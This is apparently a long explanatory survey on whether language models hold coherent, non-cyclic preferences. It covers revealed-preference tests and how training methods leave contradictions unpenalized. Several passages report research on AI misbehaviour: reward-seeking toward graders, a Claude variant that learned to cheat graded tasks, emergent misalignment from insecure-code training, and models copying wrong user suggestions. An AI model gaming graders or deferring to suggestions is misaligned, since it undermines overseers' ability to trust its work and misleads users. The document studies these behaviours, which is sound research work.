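This test is stricter than a search for cycles in that a drop from 12 wins in 20 to 11 fails the series, even though the model still prefers the ladder's outcome most of the time. It is more lenient in that a model passes if it always picks the bicycle, however long the holiday. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its success may have come from choices that never changed.

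The three sizes of GPT-5.4 show no steady improvement with scale. The table gives the share of series that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning didn't help every developer's models. GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues caution that companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

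The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Outcomes drawn at random from a varied list often differ greatly in value, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid most cycles. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder differ much less, so comparing both consistently with the same third outcome requires a finer ranking. Larger models could therefore do better at the first task without doing better at the second.

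### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels.

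The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated how large the shortfall would be if each model had one ranking and departed from it by chance. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than chance could explain. It was still too large for chance to explain when they analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts hadn't caused the excess.

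In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

This result doesn't rule out the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because the simulation assumes that chance affects every item equally. Suppose A's utility averages 2 but varies widely, with a standard deviation of 3, while B's is almost exactly 1 and C's almost exactly 0. An AI system with these utilities would pick B over C nearly every time but A over C only about 75% of the time, which breaks the strong rule even though the average utilities form a single ranking. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's in the underlying majorities, so counting those cycles would be a better test of Mazeika and colleagues' account.

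Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices and tested them on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the fitted rankings predicted the choices on those pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the car dilemmas. But in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ranking, even though the choices had failed the test for one ranking plus noise. In those cases, a mix of rankings can't explain the inconsistency.

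Some of the extra rankings reflect poor knowledge rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the US, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Giving this model the correct populations might remove the contradiction without changing its preferences.

Mixing coherent rankings doesn't protect a model from a money pump, whatever the source of the rankings. If the model picks one of the three rankings from the earlier example at random for each trade, it accepts each swap around the cycle with a probability of two thirds. An exploiter who repeats refused offers will soon bring the model back to where it started, with less money.

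### What averaging hides

Testers often average a model's answers over different wordings and orders to remove the effects of presentation. Wasson and colleagues show how much this averaging can change the result. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles in six groups of scenarios, graded by severity, and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers switched off reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

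| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

The 36 passes show that the choices have some structure, because coin tosses would put seven options in a consistent order only about once in 400 attempts. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario group. In one case, Grok went from judging physical harm the worst violation to judging it the second least bad.

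When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test, and their rankings were almost identical. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets had. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

For example, a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when the pairs are presented in that order, which is a cycle. Reversing each pair reverses the cycle. Averaging over both orders removes the cycles, because the model then picks each option in a pair half the time. Averaging can also create a cycle, as it did with the three coherent rankings.

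Whether to average results across presentations depends on the purpose of the test. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know what a model values regardless of how a question is worded, and averaging is a reasonable way to estimate that. But a customer sees the options in one order, and an exploiter can choose the order that suits it. A filter meant to catch exploitable preferences should therefore score each presentation separately and also check for cycles across presentations.

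The two studies also count failures differently. Mazeika and colleagues report the share of triples that are cycles, while the other study counts a set of seven principles, which contains 35 triples, as a failure if it has any cycle. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail. A model could therefore have a rate near 1% in the first study and still fail often in the second.

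Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the same models ranked options consistently and were strongly affected by how the options were presented. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. After the researchers corrected for the position of the options, every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the alternative. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

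When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models favoured one label more than 95% of the time, on average. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal in value. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds.

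The portfolios were probably easy to rank consistently. Each had only two numbers, and a simple formula, expected return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the open-weight models preferred one portfolio to another. A model choosing between disloyalty and unfairness has no such formula. Consistent choices about investments are therefore weak evidence that a model would choose consistently between moral principles.

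### Purchases under different budgets

Economists can test an agent by recording what it buys at different prices and checking whether any consistent preferences could explain all the purchases. The agent doesn't have to compare options in pairs.

Suppose an agent visits two shops with $5 to spend in each. In the first, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it buys two apples and one loaf. In the second, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys one apple and two loaves. In the first shop, it could have bought one apple and two loaves for $4 and had $1 left to spend, so its choice shows that it prefers two apples and one loaf. Its choice in the second shop shows the opposite preference, because two apples and one loaf would have cost only $4 there.

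The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If an agent buys one basket when another would have cost no more, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. GARP forbids a chain of these choices from leading back to the first basket if, at any step, the rejected basket would have cost less.

Afriat's theorem, published by the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967, states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, in which more of any good is better, makes every purchase the best the agent could afford. The tester can check GARP without knowing or guessing that function.

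The money pump index measures how serious a violation is. A trader who knows the agent's habits can buy two apples and a loaf for $4 in the second shop and sell them to the agent for $5 in the first. The trader can also buy one apple and two loaves for $4 in the first shop and sell them for $5 in the second. The index divides the trader's profit by what the agent spent:

((5 − 4) + (5 − 4)) / (5 + 5) = 2/10

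The trader can therefore take 20% of the agent's spending. If the agent had bought more of whichever good was cheaper, the trader would have paid $5 for each basket and sold it for $4.

With more purchases, there can be many cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases of three goods contain three cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%. Their average, about 19%, is a common measure of the agent's overall inconsistency. But 25 purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, which is too many to check. Kader estimates the average by sampling sets of cycles from which all the others can be built.

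Afriat's efficiency index measures violations by how far the agent's budgets must shrink, all by the same proportion, before the contradictions disappear. In the two shops, they disappear when the budget falls below $4, because the agent could then no longer have afforded the basket it rejected. The index is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, and its distance from 1 is 0.2, the same as the money pump index. The two measures often differ when a cycle's steps waste different shares of the budget, because the efficiency index depends on the step that wastes the smallest share, while the money pump index adds up the waste at every step.

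The amount of data strongly affects whether an agent passes. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) applied the test to 154 people who had each made choices in 50 periods, and only 20 passed. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision. An agent can have a near-perfect index and still commit small violations, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is more consistent than these people. The experiment also used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gave the model few chances to contradict itself. In later work that Andrews cites, giving a model a specialist role such as "economist" made it substantially less likely to satisfy GARP.

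### Scoring models without correct answers

In *Revealed Rationality* (current version August 2026), Andrews proposes using theorems like Afriat's to score AI systems. A tester generates choice problems, records the model's answers, and calculates how far the answers are from satisfying the theorem's condition. For beliefs, the score is the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. For purchases, it is one minus the efficiency index. Nobody has to decide which choices are correct, so a tester can generate as many problems as the available computing power allows.

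Like the Dutch-book test, GARP detects every contradiction in the recorded answers, because it covers chains of any length. A search for cycles of three options could miss a contradiction that takes five purchases to appear. New purchases could still contradict the old ones, so Andrews suggests having a second model, which would act as the exploiter, look for problems on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

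Andrews prefers the efficiency index to the money pump index because it is more useful as a training penalty. It changes gradually as purchases change, whereas the money pump index can jump after a small change. But the efficiency index can miss a violation when two baskets cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes this problem if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the current prices and budget.

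The proposal also requires deciding who the agent is. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since its choices as a cautious pensioner needn't match its choices as a young investor. Within a role, however, contradictions caused by different wordings count against the model, which is stricter than averaging its choices across wordings before checking them.

Andrews's main caveat is that a coherent model can have terrible goals, so the score can only supplement other tests. The score also depends on which theorem the tester uses. Some people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Standard expected utility theory treats this preference as a violation, although it may be sensible caution in an AI system. A tester can use a weaker theory that permits it. Andrews's combined test of beliefs and preferences covers only choices between sums of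 money.

A model can also get a perfect score with a trivial rule. If it always spends the same share of its budget on each good, it satisfies GARP whatever the goods are, because a simple utility function produces those purchases. It would buy as much medicine for a healthy household as for a sick one. A model that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet also has a perfectly transitive ranking. A model trained on these scores alone might learn such a rule.

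### From a score to a selection

These tests record linked choices and score them together, but researchers ran them on models that were already available, so no score decided whether a model stayed in use. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their score as a training signal in future work, and Andrews's training penalty is only a proposal.

Two of the studies did change models' preferences, but by training them towards a chosen target. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios like an investor with a particular attitude to risk. Their main training score measured how far the model's odds were from the target investor's for each pair of portfolios, so it was a form of separate scoring. On new portfolios, the model's bias towards one label almost vanished. Its transitivity score rose from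 0.994 to 1 with a nearly risk-neutral target but fell to 0.958 with a more cautious one. Training towards a perfectly coherent target therefore doesn't guarantee fewer cycles if the model only approximates that target.

A laboratory could turn one of these tests into a release rule by refusing to release any model below a minimum score. The choice of test would greatly affect which models were released. A rule that required 70% on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, with reasoning on, would release GPT-5.4 Mini and block the larger GPT-5.4. Gemma 4 31B would do well under a rule based on the car dilemmas, where one ranking was enough to account for its answers, but badly under a rule based on whether a worse third portfolio changed its preferences, a test on which it scored lowest of the 12 models.

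A release rule would also need evidence that the test predicts how a model behaves in use. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had estimated. The largest models named their highest-rated option just over 60% of the time. A consistent ranking in forced choices can therefore be a poor predictor of what a model chooses when nobody lists the options.

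A leaderboard that averages scores from separate tasks doesn't penalize preference cycles, for the same reason that agents X and Y in the first section had equal scores. Adding a coherence test would help only a little. If a leaderboard averages ten task scores and a coherence score with equal weight, a model that scores 20 points lower than its rival on coherence can make up the difference by scoring two points higher on each of the ten tasks. Requiring a minimum coherence score for release would prevent a model from offsetting low coherence this way.

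## What standard language-model training compares and what it leaves uncompared

A coherence test can keep a model from being released, but the model's preferences come from its training. Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss is the sum of many terms, each calculated from a small part of the model's output. If two contradictory answers never enter the same term, they are scored separately, and any penalty for the contradiction must be indirect.

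### Pretraining on authors who disagree

In pretraining, the model works through a huge collection of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Each token adds one term to the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The term compares a prediction with the text, never with a prediction the model made in another document.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proved that even a perfect predictor can be incoherent. Suppose one author always asserts a certain claim, another always denies it, and each writes half the texts. Each author has a favourite style but sometimes writes in the other's. If the correlation between author and style is ρ, each author uses their favourite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.4, that is 0.7, so a text in the first author's favourite style has a 70% chance of being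 by that author. The best predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in that style and 0.3 in the other.

An exploiter can sell a $1 ticket on the claim for 70 cents in the first style and buy one for 30 cents in the second. If the claim is true, the $1 from the ticket bought covers the $1 owed on the ticket sold. If it is false, neither ticket pays. The exploiter earns 40 cents either way, or 20 cents if limited to one ticket in total, as in Andrews and Sarkar's test.

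Within each style the predictor is coherent, since it gives the claim 0.7 and its denial 0.3 in one style and the reverse in the other. More text and a larger model won't remove the contradiction between styles, because they only bring the model closer to the best predictor, which has the same contradiction. A predictor that gave the claim 0.5 in both styles would have no contradiction to exploit, but its average loss on the claim would be higher, at 0.693 compared with 0.611 for the incoherent one.

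Dragonevskiy accepts that a text predictor isn't making a mistake when it uses style as evidence about who is writing. But a person who asks the finished model a question chooses the language and format freely, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The loss contains no information about which phrasings users will treat as equivalent, and the exploiter collects the 40 cents even if the prices were reasonable predictions.

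The reply holds only for phrasings that are equivalent. The right answer to a question may depend on whether it is asked in a surgeon's vocabulary or a patient's. Someone has to decide which differences in wording matter, just as a filter's designer has to decide what counts as the same option.

Pretraining can teach a model cyclic choices in the same way. Suppose equal numbers of writers share each of the three board members' rankings from earlier (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B). A model that accurately predicts how these writers complete "Between A and B, I prefer", and the same sentence for the other two pairs, will reproduce the board's cycle.

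Within a single document, by contrast, training favors consistency. Once a text has asserted the disputed claim, only the first author can have written it, so the best prediction is that the rest of the text will agree. This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were almost coherent when it gave them all in one session.

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually follows pretraining, applies the same token-by-token loss to example conversations, so it adds no new comparisons. When Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small model only on whether claims were true, the model became more accurate but less coherent about pairs of claims joined by "and".

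### One score for each answer

Many developers next train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Here, two answers do enter the same term. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer y to a prompt has a score r(y), and

P(y preferred to y′) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′))

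Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of half a point gives 62%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the labeller chose.

The reward model gives each answer a single score, so its preferences among answers to the same prompt can't form a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. This limits what the model can learn from labellers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, scores can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

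Suppose the three groups of authors above are labellers comparing three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. The table gives the average loss per comparison for three possible fits.

| Fit | A against B | B against C | C against A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A scores half a point more | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
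| A separate probability for each pair | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |

Raising A's score improves the prediction for A against B but worsens the one for C against A by more. The same happens when B's or C's score is raised, so the reward model fits best by scoring all three equally. A model that could give each pair its own probability would fit better by reproducing the cycle. The reward model can't do this only because it gives each of A, B and C a single score.

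Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of labellers produce a majority cycle among three answers. As the number of answers grows, a cycle among some of them becomes almost certain, provided that labellers' rankings vary at random and no answer is better than another by more than a fixed amount. This may overstate how common cycles are in practice, since real answers include some that hardly anyone would choose.

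The single score also gives much less protection against cycles than it seems to, because it belongs to an answer to a particular prompt. It removes the labellers' cycle when A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, but the cycle can survive in full when the options appear in three separate prompts. Suppose users ask the language model "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" as separate questions. The reward model now scores six prompt-answer pairs, and nothing ties the score for choosing A in one question to the score for choosing A in another. It can therefore fit all three majorities exactly by scoring A higher in the first question, B in the second and C in the third. A language model trained to get the highest score will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time.

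### Training without the single score

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, replaces the reward model with a network that directly estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Developers then train two language models against each other to produce the answer that people would prefer.

In the three-answer example, a model that always gives A loses two times in three to an opponent that gives C. If the model switches to C, the opponent can switch to B, and if the model then switches to B, the opponent can switch to A. The only stable solution is to give each answer a third of the time, which wins half the time against any opponent. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the solution settles on a single answer only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth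 narrowly beats each of them, so the trained model always gives the fourth.

Dropping the single score therefore changes how training handles disagreement among labellers. With a reward model, a small error in the three fitted scores would break the tie, and a language model trained hard enough on them would give one answer almost every time. Nash learning keeps all three answers in use, which is attractive when the prompt asks for an opinion. But it removes the single score, the only component that excluded cycles by construction, and it still doesn't compare the language model's own choices across different prompts.

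### Undoing work in one episode or in three

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a common method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt gets a reward. In the simplest version, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average for that prompt. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

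Suppose a model maintains a program that can use any of three software libraries. The model prefers library A to B, B to C, and C to A. In one task, the program uses C and the model can switch it to B. In a second, it uses B and the model can switch it to A. In a third, it uses A and the model can switch it to C. The reward is 1 if the program works at the end and 0 if it doesn't.

All three libraries work, so all three switches get the full score of 1. If five of the model's eight attempts at the last task switch to C and the other three keep A, all eight score 1. The average is then 1 and every advantage is 0, so these scores provide no training signal to change the preference. The attempts that moved the program from C to B and from B to A belong to other groups, each with its own average.

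Now suppose the switches occur within one long task. The model has 12 steps in which to add ten features, and each feature or switch takes one step. Six attempts never change library, finish on time and get a reward of 1. The other two switch from C to B to A and back to C, which leaves nine steps for ten features, so they get 0. The average reward is 0.75. The six successful attempts have an advantage of 0.25 and the two circular ones have −0.75, so training makes circular switching less likely.

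That pressure depends on a tight step limit. With 13 steps, the circular attempts would also finish, and all eight attempts would get the same reward. Even with 12, the model could improve by learning never to switch libraries mid-task, which would leave its cyclic preferences unchanged.

The way developers build training tasks usually keeps contradictory choices in different episodes from affecting the same environment. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on how AI companies train models, argues that a task is most useful for training when many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel. For example, a thousand coding agents can each start from a copy of the same software. This makes their attempts easy to compare, but it also means that no agent starts with software that another episode has changed.

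An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how far answers to the same question can diverge when training rewards each prompt separately. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt said that someone had suggested a particular option, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and trained each version on 1,600 questions with eight answers per question.

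The models then answered 512 test questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Such a model answers B to a sum if someone suggests B, and D if someone suggests D. During training, all eight answers in a group responded to the same suggestion, so no comparison exposed this inconsistency.

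These contradictory answers were also wrong, and a model that could do the arithmetic reliably would have scored higher. But for a weak model, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The result concerns contradictory factual answers rather than a preference cycle, but training omits the same comparison in both cases.

Soubki and colleagues also give an equation for how a training step changes a trait that the reward doesn't mention:

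change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how much of the trait a prompt-answer pair shows, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that pair's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and a step multiplies the probability of each polite answer by 1.2 and each of the others by 0.8. The polite share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an increase of 0.1, which is equal to the covariance of s and ω. This relation is the Price equation from evolutionary biology without its second term, which is needed when the same text can show a different amount of the trait after training. Soubki and colleagues call a change like the one in this example "trait hitchhiking", and it is close to what Sober calls selection of a trait.

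This equation can't represent a preference cycle directly, because no single prompt-answer pair contains one. A researcher could use the equation to track the frequency of each choice and then check whether the new frequencies form a cycle. But the covariance for each choice would still depend on how training rewarded that choice, not on whether it was consistent with the others.

### Can general training produce coherence indirectly?

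The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so a training step on one prompt can change its answers to many others. This is the most plausible way for coherence to spread without a joint score. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous medical advice and suggesting theft as a way to make money. Beneficial effects can also spread. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on traits such as concern for human welfare into a model's training, the model improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice.

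If preferences spread as readily, correcting a model's choice between C and A in one task might correct it everywhere. But training can also teach a model to behave differently in different contexts. Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version in other situations. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

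Shared weights therefore allow a correction to spread but don't guarantee that it will. Dragonevskiy's best predictor could keep all its knowledge in one set of weights and still give 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other, because doing so lowers its loss.

Longer tasks add more direct pressure toward coherence, because the same final reward depends on more of a model's choices. Gillen gives the example of someone who doesn't pick up free money on Tuesdays because Tuesday is their day for not caring about money. On Wednesday they will be annoyed about this and try to change. For training to have the same effect, an episode has to include both days and its reward has to depend on the total, as with Yudkowsky's fruit trades.

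The argument from varied training starts with the behavioral selection model. *Physics of RL* describes this as the view that a way of thinking that "correlates with high reward will increase throughout RL" (reinforcement learning). The post uses a simple mathematical model to examine when this favours reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and acting on it. An AI system could instead learn a separate trick for each training environment, and in the mathematical model both approaches can eventually earn full reward.

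Each approach improves with use. But if skill at reward-seeking carries over from one environment to another, training in each new environment strengthens it in all the others, whereas local tricks help mostly where the system learned them. With enough environments, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, but only if it gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the tricks do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues, though informally, that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context because that goal is reinforced in more circumstances.

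Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to find out what makes misaligned traits spread. The framework describes which training pressures make a trait more common, and it predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments.

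None of these three works is about preference coherence. Their reasoning would apply to it if one consistent ranking raised rewards in many environments, and if learning to be consistent in one environment helped in the others. The first condition is plausible for long tasks in which reversals waste time. But when tasks are short and graded separately, a consistent ranking may bring no extra reward, and then adding thousands more such tasks gives no reason to expect consistency to spread.

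Reward-seeking doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. Suppose graders reward choosing A over B in one task, B over C in another, and C over A in a third. A perfect reward-seeker will make all three choices. It has one consistent goal, to get high grades, but its choices among A, B and C form a cycle. More varied training could make such a system more coherent about grades without making it more coherent about the options its users care about.

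It is also unclear how regularly training produces reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. If varied training doesn't reliably produce reward-seeking, which raises rewards directly, it gives us little reason to expect coherent preferences, which often don't raise rewards at all.

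### What opponents in training look for

Self-play trains a model against a copy or another version of itself, but it does not supply the exploiter that ordinary training lacks. In Nash learning, the opponent is rewarded for producing a better answer to the same prompt. When the model always answers A, the opponent can find C, which the labellers prefer to A, and further training then moves around the cycle in the labellers' preferences. But the model never has to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, so the opponent cannot find a cycle in the model's own choices.

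A different game could give the opponent a reason to look for incoherent preferences. Two copies of a model might trade goods over a long episode, each rewarded for the money it has left. A copy that ran a money pump on the other would gain, and training would make the victim less likely to accept the trades. However, this reward would also penalize a copy that paid once for something it consistently preferred. The victim could also stop buying, as agent X could, and the opponent could probably gain just as much by bargaining harder.

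Adversarial training for safety usually targets individual bad answers. A person or another model searches for a prompt that gets a harmful or mistaken answer, and developers train the model not to give that answer. The attacker needs only one bad answer to succeed, so they have no reason to look for a preference cycle among harmless answers.

Dragonevskiy points out that "self-consistency" methods reward agreement among a model's answers to the same question, not coherence between related claims. Suppose a model answers each of the questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" 20 times, always choosing A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. Its answers to each question agree perfectly, but its preferences form a cycle.

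Unlike standard training, some research methods combine answers to different prompts in one term of the training objective. Dragonevskiy cites work that penalizes a model for answering paraphrases of a question differently, and work that penalizes it for breaking rules from a fixed list. These methods cover only the relations that someone has specified beforehand. To find other contradictions, training would need an opponent that can choose several related questions, combine the model's answers, and earn more when they conflict.

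## Training a language model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained a language model against a bettor, the kind of opponent that standard training lacks, though this bettor exploits the model's probabilities rather than its preferences. The method adds the bettor's guaranteed profit to the model's loss, so training makes the model's answers to related questions harder to exploit.

### From a contradiction to a change in the weights

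Each training step has four parts:

1. A program fills in templates to produce related claims, such as "River A is longer than river B" and "It is not the case that river A is longer than river B". It knows which of them can be true together because it wrote them.
2. The model judges each claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The program reads the model's probabilities from the first token of its answer.
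3. A bettor finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, buying and selling at most one $1 ticket in total.
4. The training algorithm multiplies this profit by a constant, adds it to the loss on ordinary factual questions, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the total.

The bettor combines only two answers at a time, which lets it exploit two kinds of contradiction. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a claim should get the same probability in both formats. The bettor's profit is half the discrepancy. If the model gives a claim 0.8 and its negation 0.5, the bettor sells half a ticket on each for 65 cents in total and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, earning 15 cents. If the model gives the claim 0.8 in Russian and 0.4 in English, the bettor earns 20 cents.

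Lowering either the 0.8 or the 0.5 would reduce the first penalty equally well. The bettor's profit doesn't indicate which answer is wrong, so that information has to come from the rest of the loss.

Dragonevskiy chose these two contradictions after testing four existing models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Pooled over the main kinds of contradiction, the median profit against each model was at most 0.024 per ticket, below the 0.05 threshold for ending the project. But pooling hid failures on negation. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes the checks on conjunction and transitivity (if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C). It fails only on negation, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 2 instead of 1. The median profit against the smallest model on negations in Russian was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5. The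 largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but less so about mountain heights and river lengths, where its factual knowledge was weaker.

### Coherent answers that ignore the truth

The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy trained it four times on factual questions alone and four times with the bettor added. Within each group of four, every run used a different random seed. The table shows average results on claims that weren't in the training data.

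| | Original model | Task training alone | Task training and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

Training against the bettor almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, but the averages combine runs with very different results. The best run had a negation profit of 0.006 and was about as accurate as the models trained on the task alone. In two of the four runs, accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance.

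These models had become coherent by sacrificing accuracy, in one of two ways. Some gave every claim a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of a claim and its negation then add up to 1, and the answers match across formats, so the bettor earns nothing. This is an easy way to avoid exploitation, like agent X's refusal of every trade. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. For example, a model can give a probability of 1 to the claim that the Thames is longer than the Nile, and 0 to its negation, without offering the bettor a guaranteed profit.

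A penalty on hedging would prevent only the first. Collin Burns and colleagues had used one in an earlier method, which *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes. They trained a small detector to read a probability q for a claim and q′ for its negation from a language model's internal state, by minimizing

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

Giving 0.5 to both makes the first term zero but the second 0.25. Giving 1 to one and 0 to the other makes both terms zero, even if the model assigns them the wrong way round.

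### Adding a score for accuracy

Dragonevskiy's second experiment therefore added an accuracy penalty equal to half the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth. An answer of 0.5 now received a penalty of 0.125, and a certain but wrong answer received 0.5. The penalty didn't apply to claims about invented things, where 0.5 is an honest answer.

The main comparison used ten seeds with the bettor and accuracy term and ten with task training alone. During each run, a program scored the model every 200 steps for accuracy and both kinds of contradiction, and kept the best version. The program is a selection filter that scores accuracy and contradictions jointly, but it can only choose among the versions that training produces. In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the accuracy term but no bettor, to separate their effects.

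| | Original model | Task training alone | Accuracy term added | Accuracy term and bettor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The accuracy term trains the model to assign probability 1 to a true claim and 0 to its negation. It scores each answer separately, but as both approach the truth, their sum approaches 1, which reduces the contradiction between them. The accuracy term cut the bettor's profit on negations by a factor of 2.4, and training against the bettor cut it by a further factor of about 80. Across formats, only training against the bettor helped.

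Improving coherence no longer reduced accuracy on facts, which was 84.8% with the bettor and accuracy term and 83.2% with task training alone. Eight of the ten runs with the bettor met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. Of the other two, one clearly deteriorated and one narrowly missed the standard.

Training on the task alone made the model more accurate but less coherent, both on pairs of claims joined by "and" and on transitivity, where the mean profit from violations rose from 0.0036 to 0.020. This is evidence against the view that pressure for competence is enough to make a model coherent, though it comes from brief training of a small model on a narrow set of facts.

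With the bettor and accuracy term, the profit from breaches of transitivity fell to 0.0015, only about a fifth of a cent per $1 ticket lower than in the original model. Dragonevskiy's theory predicted no such improvement, because the bettor never combined three claims. The training and test claims shared phrases such as "longer than", which may explain how the effect spread.

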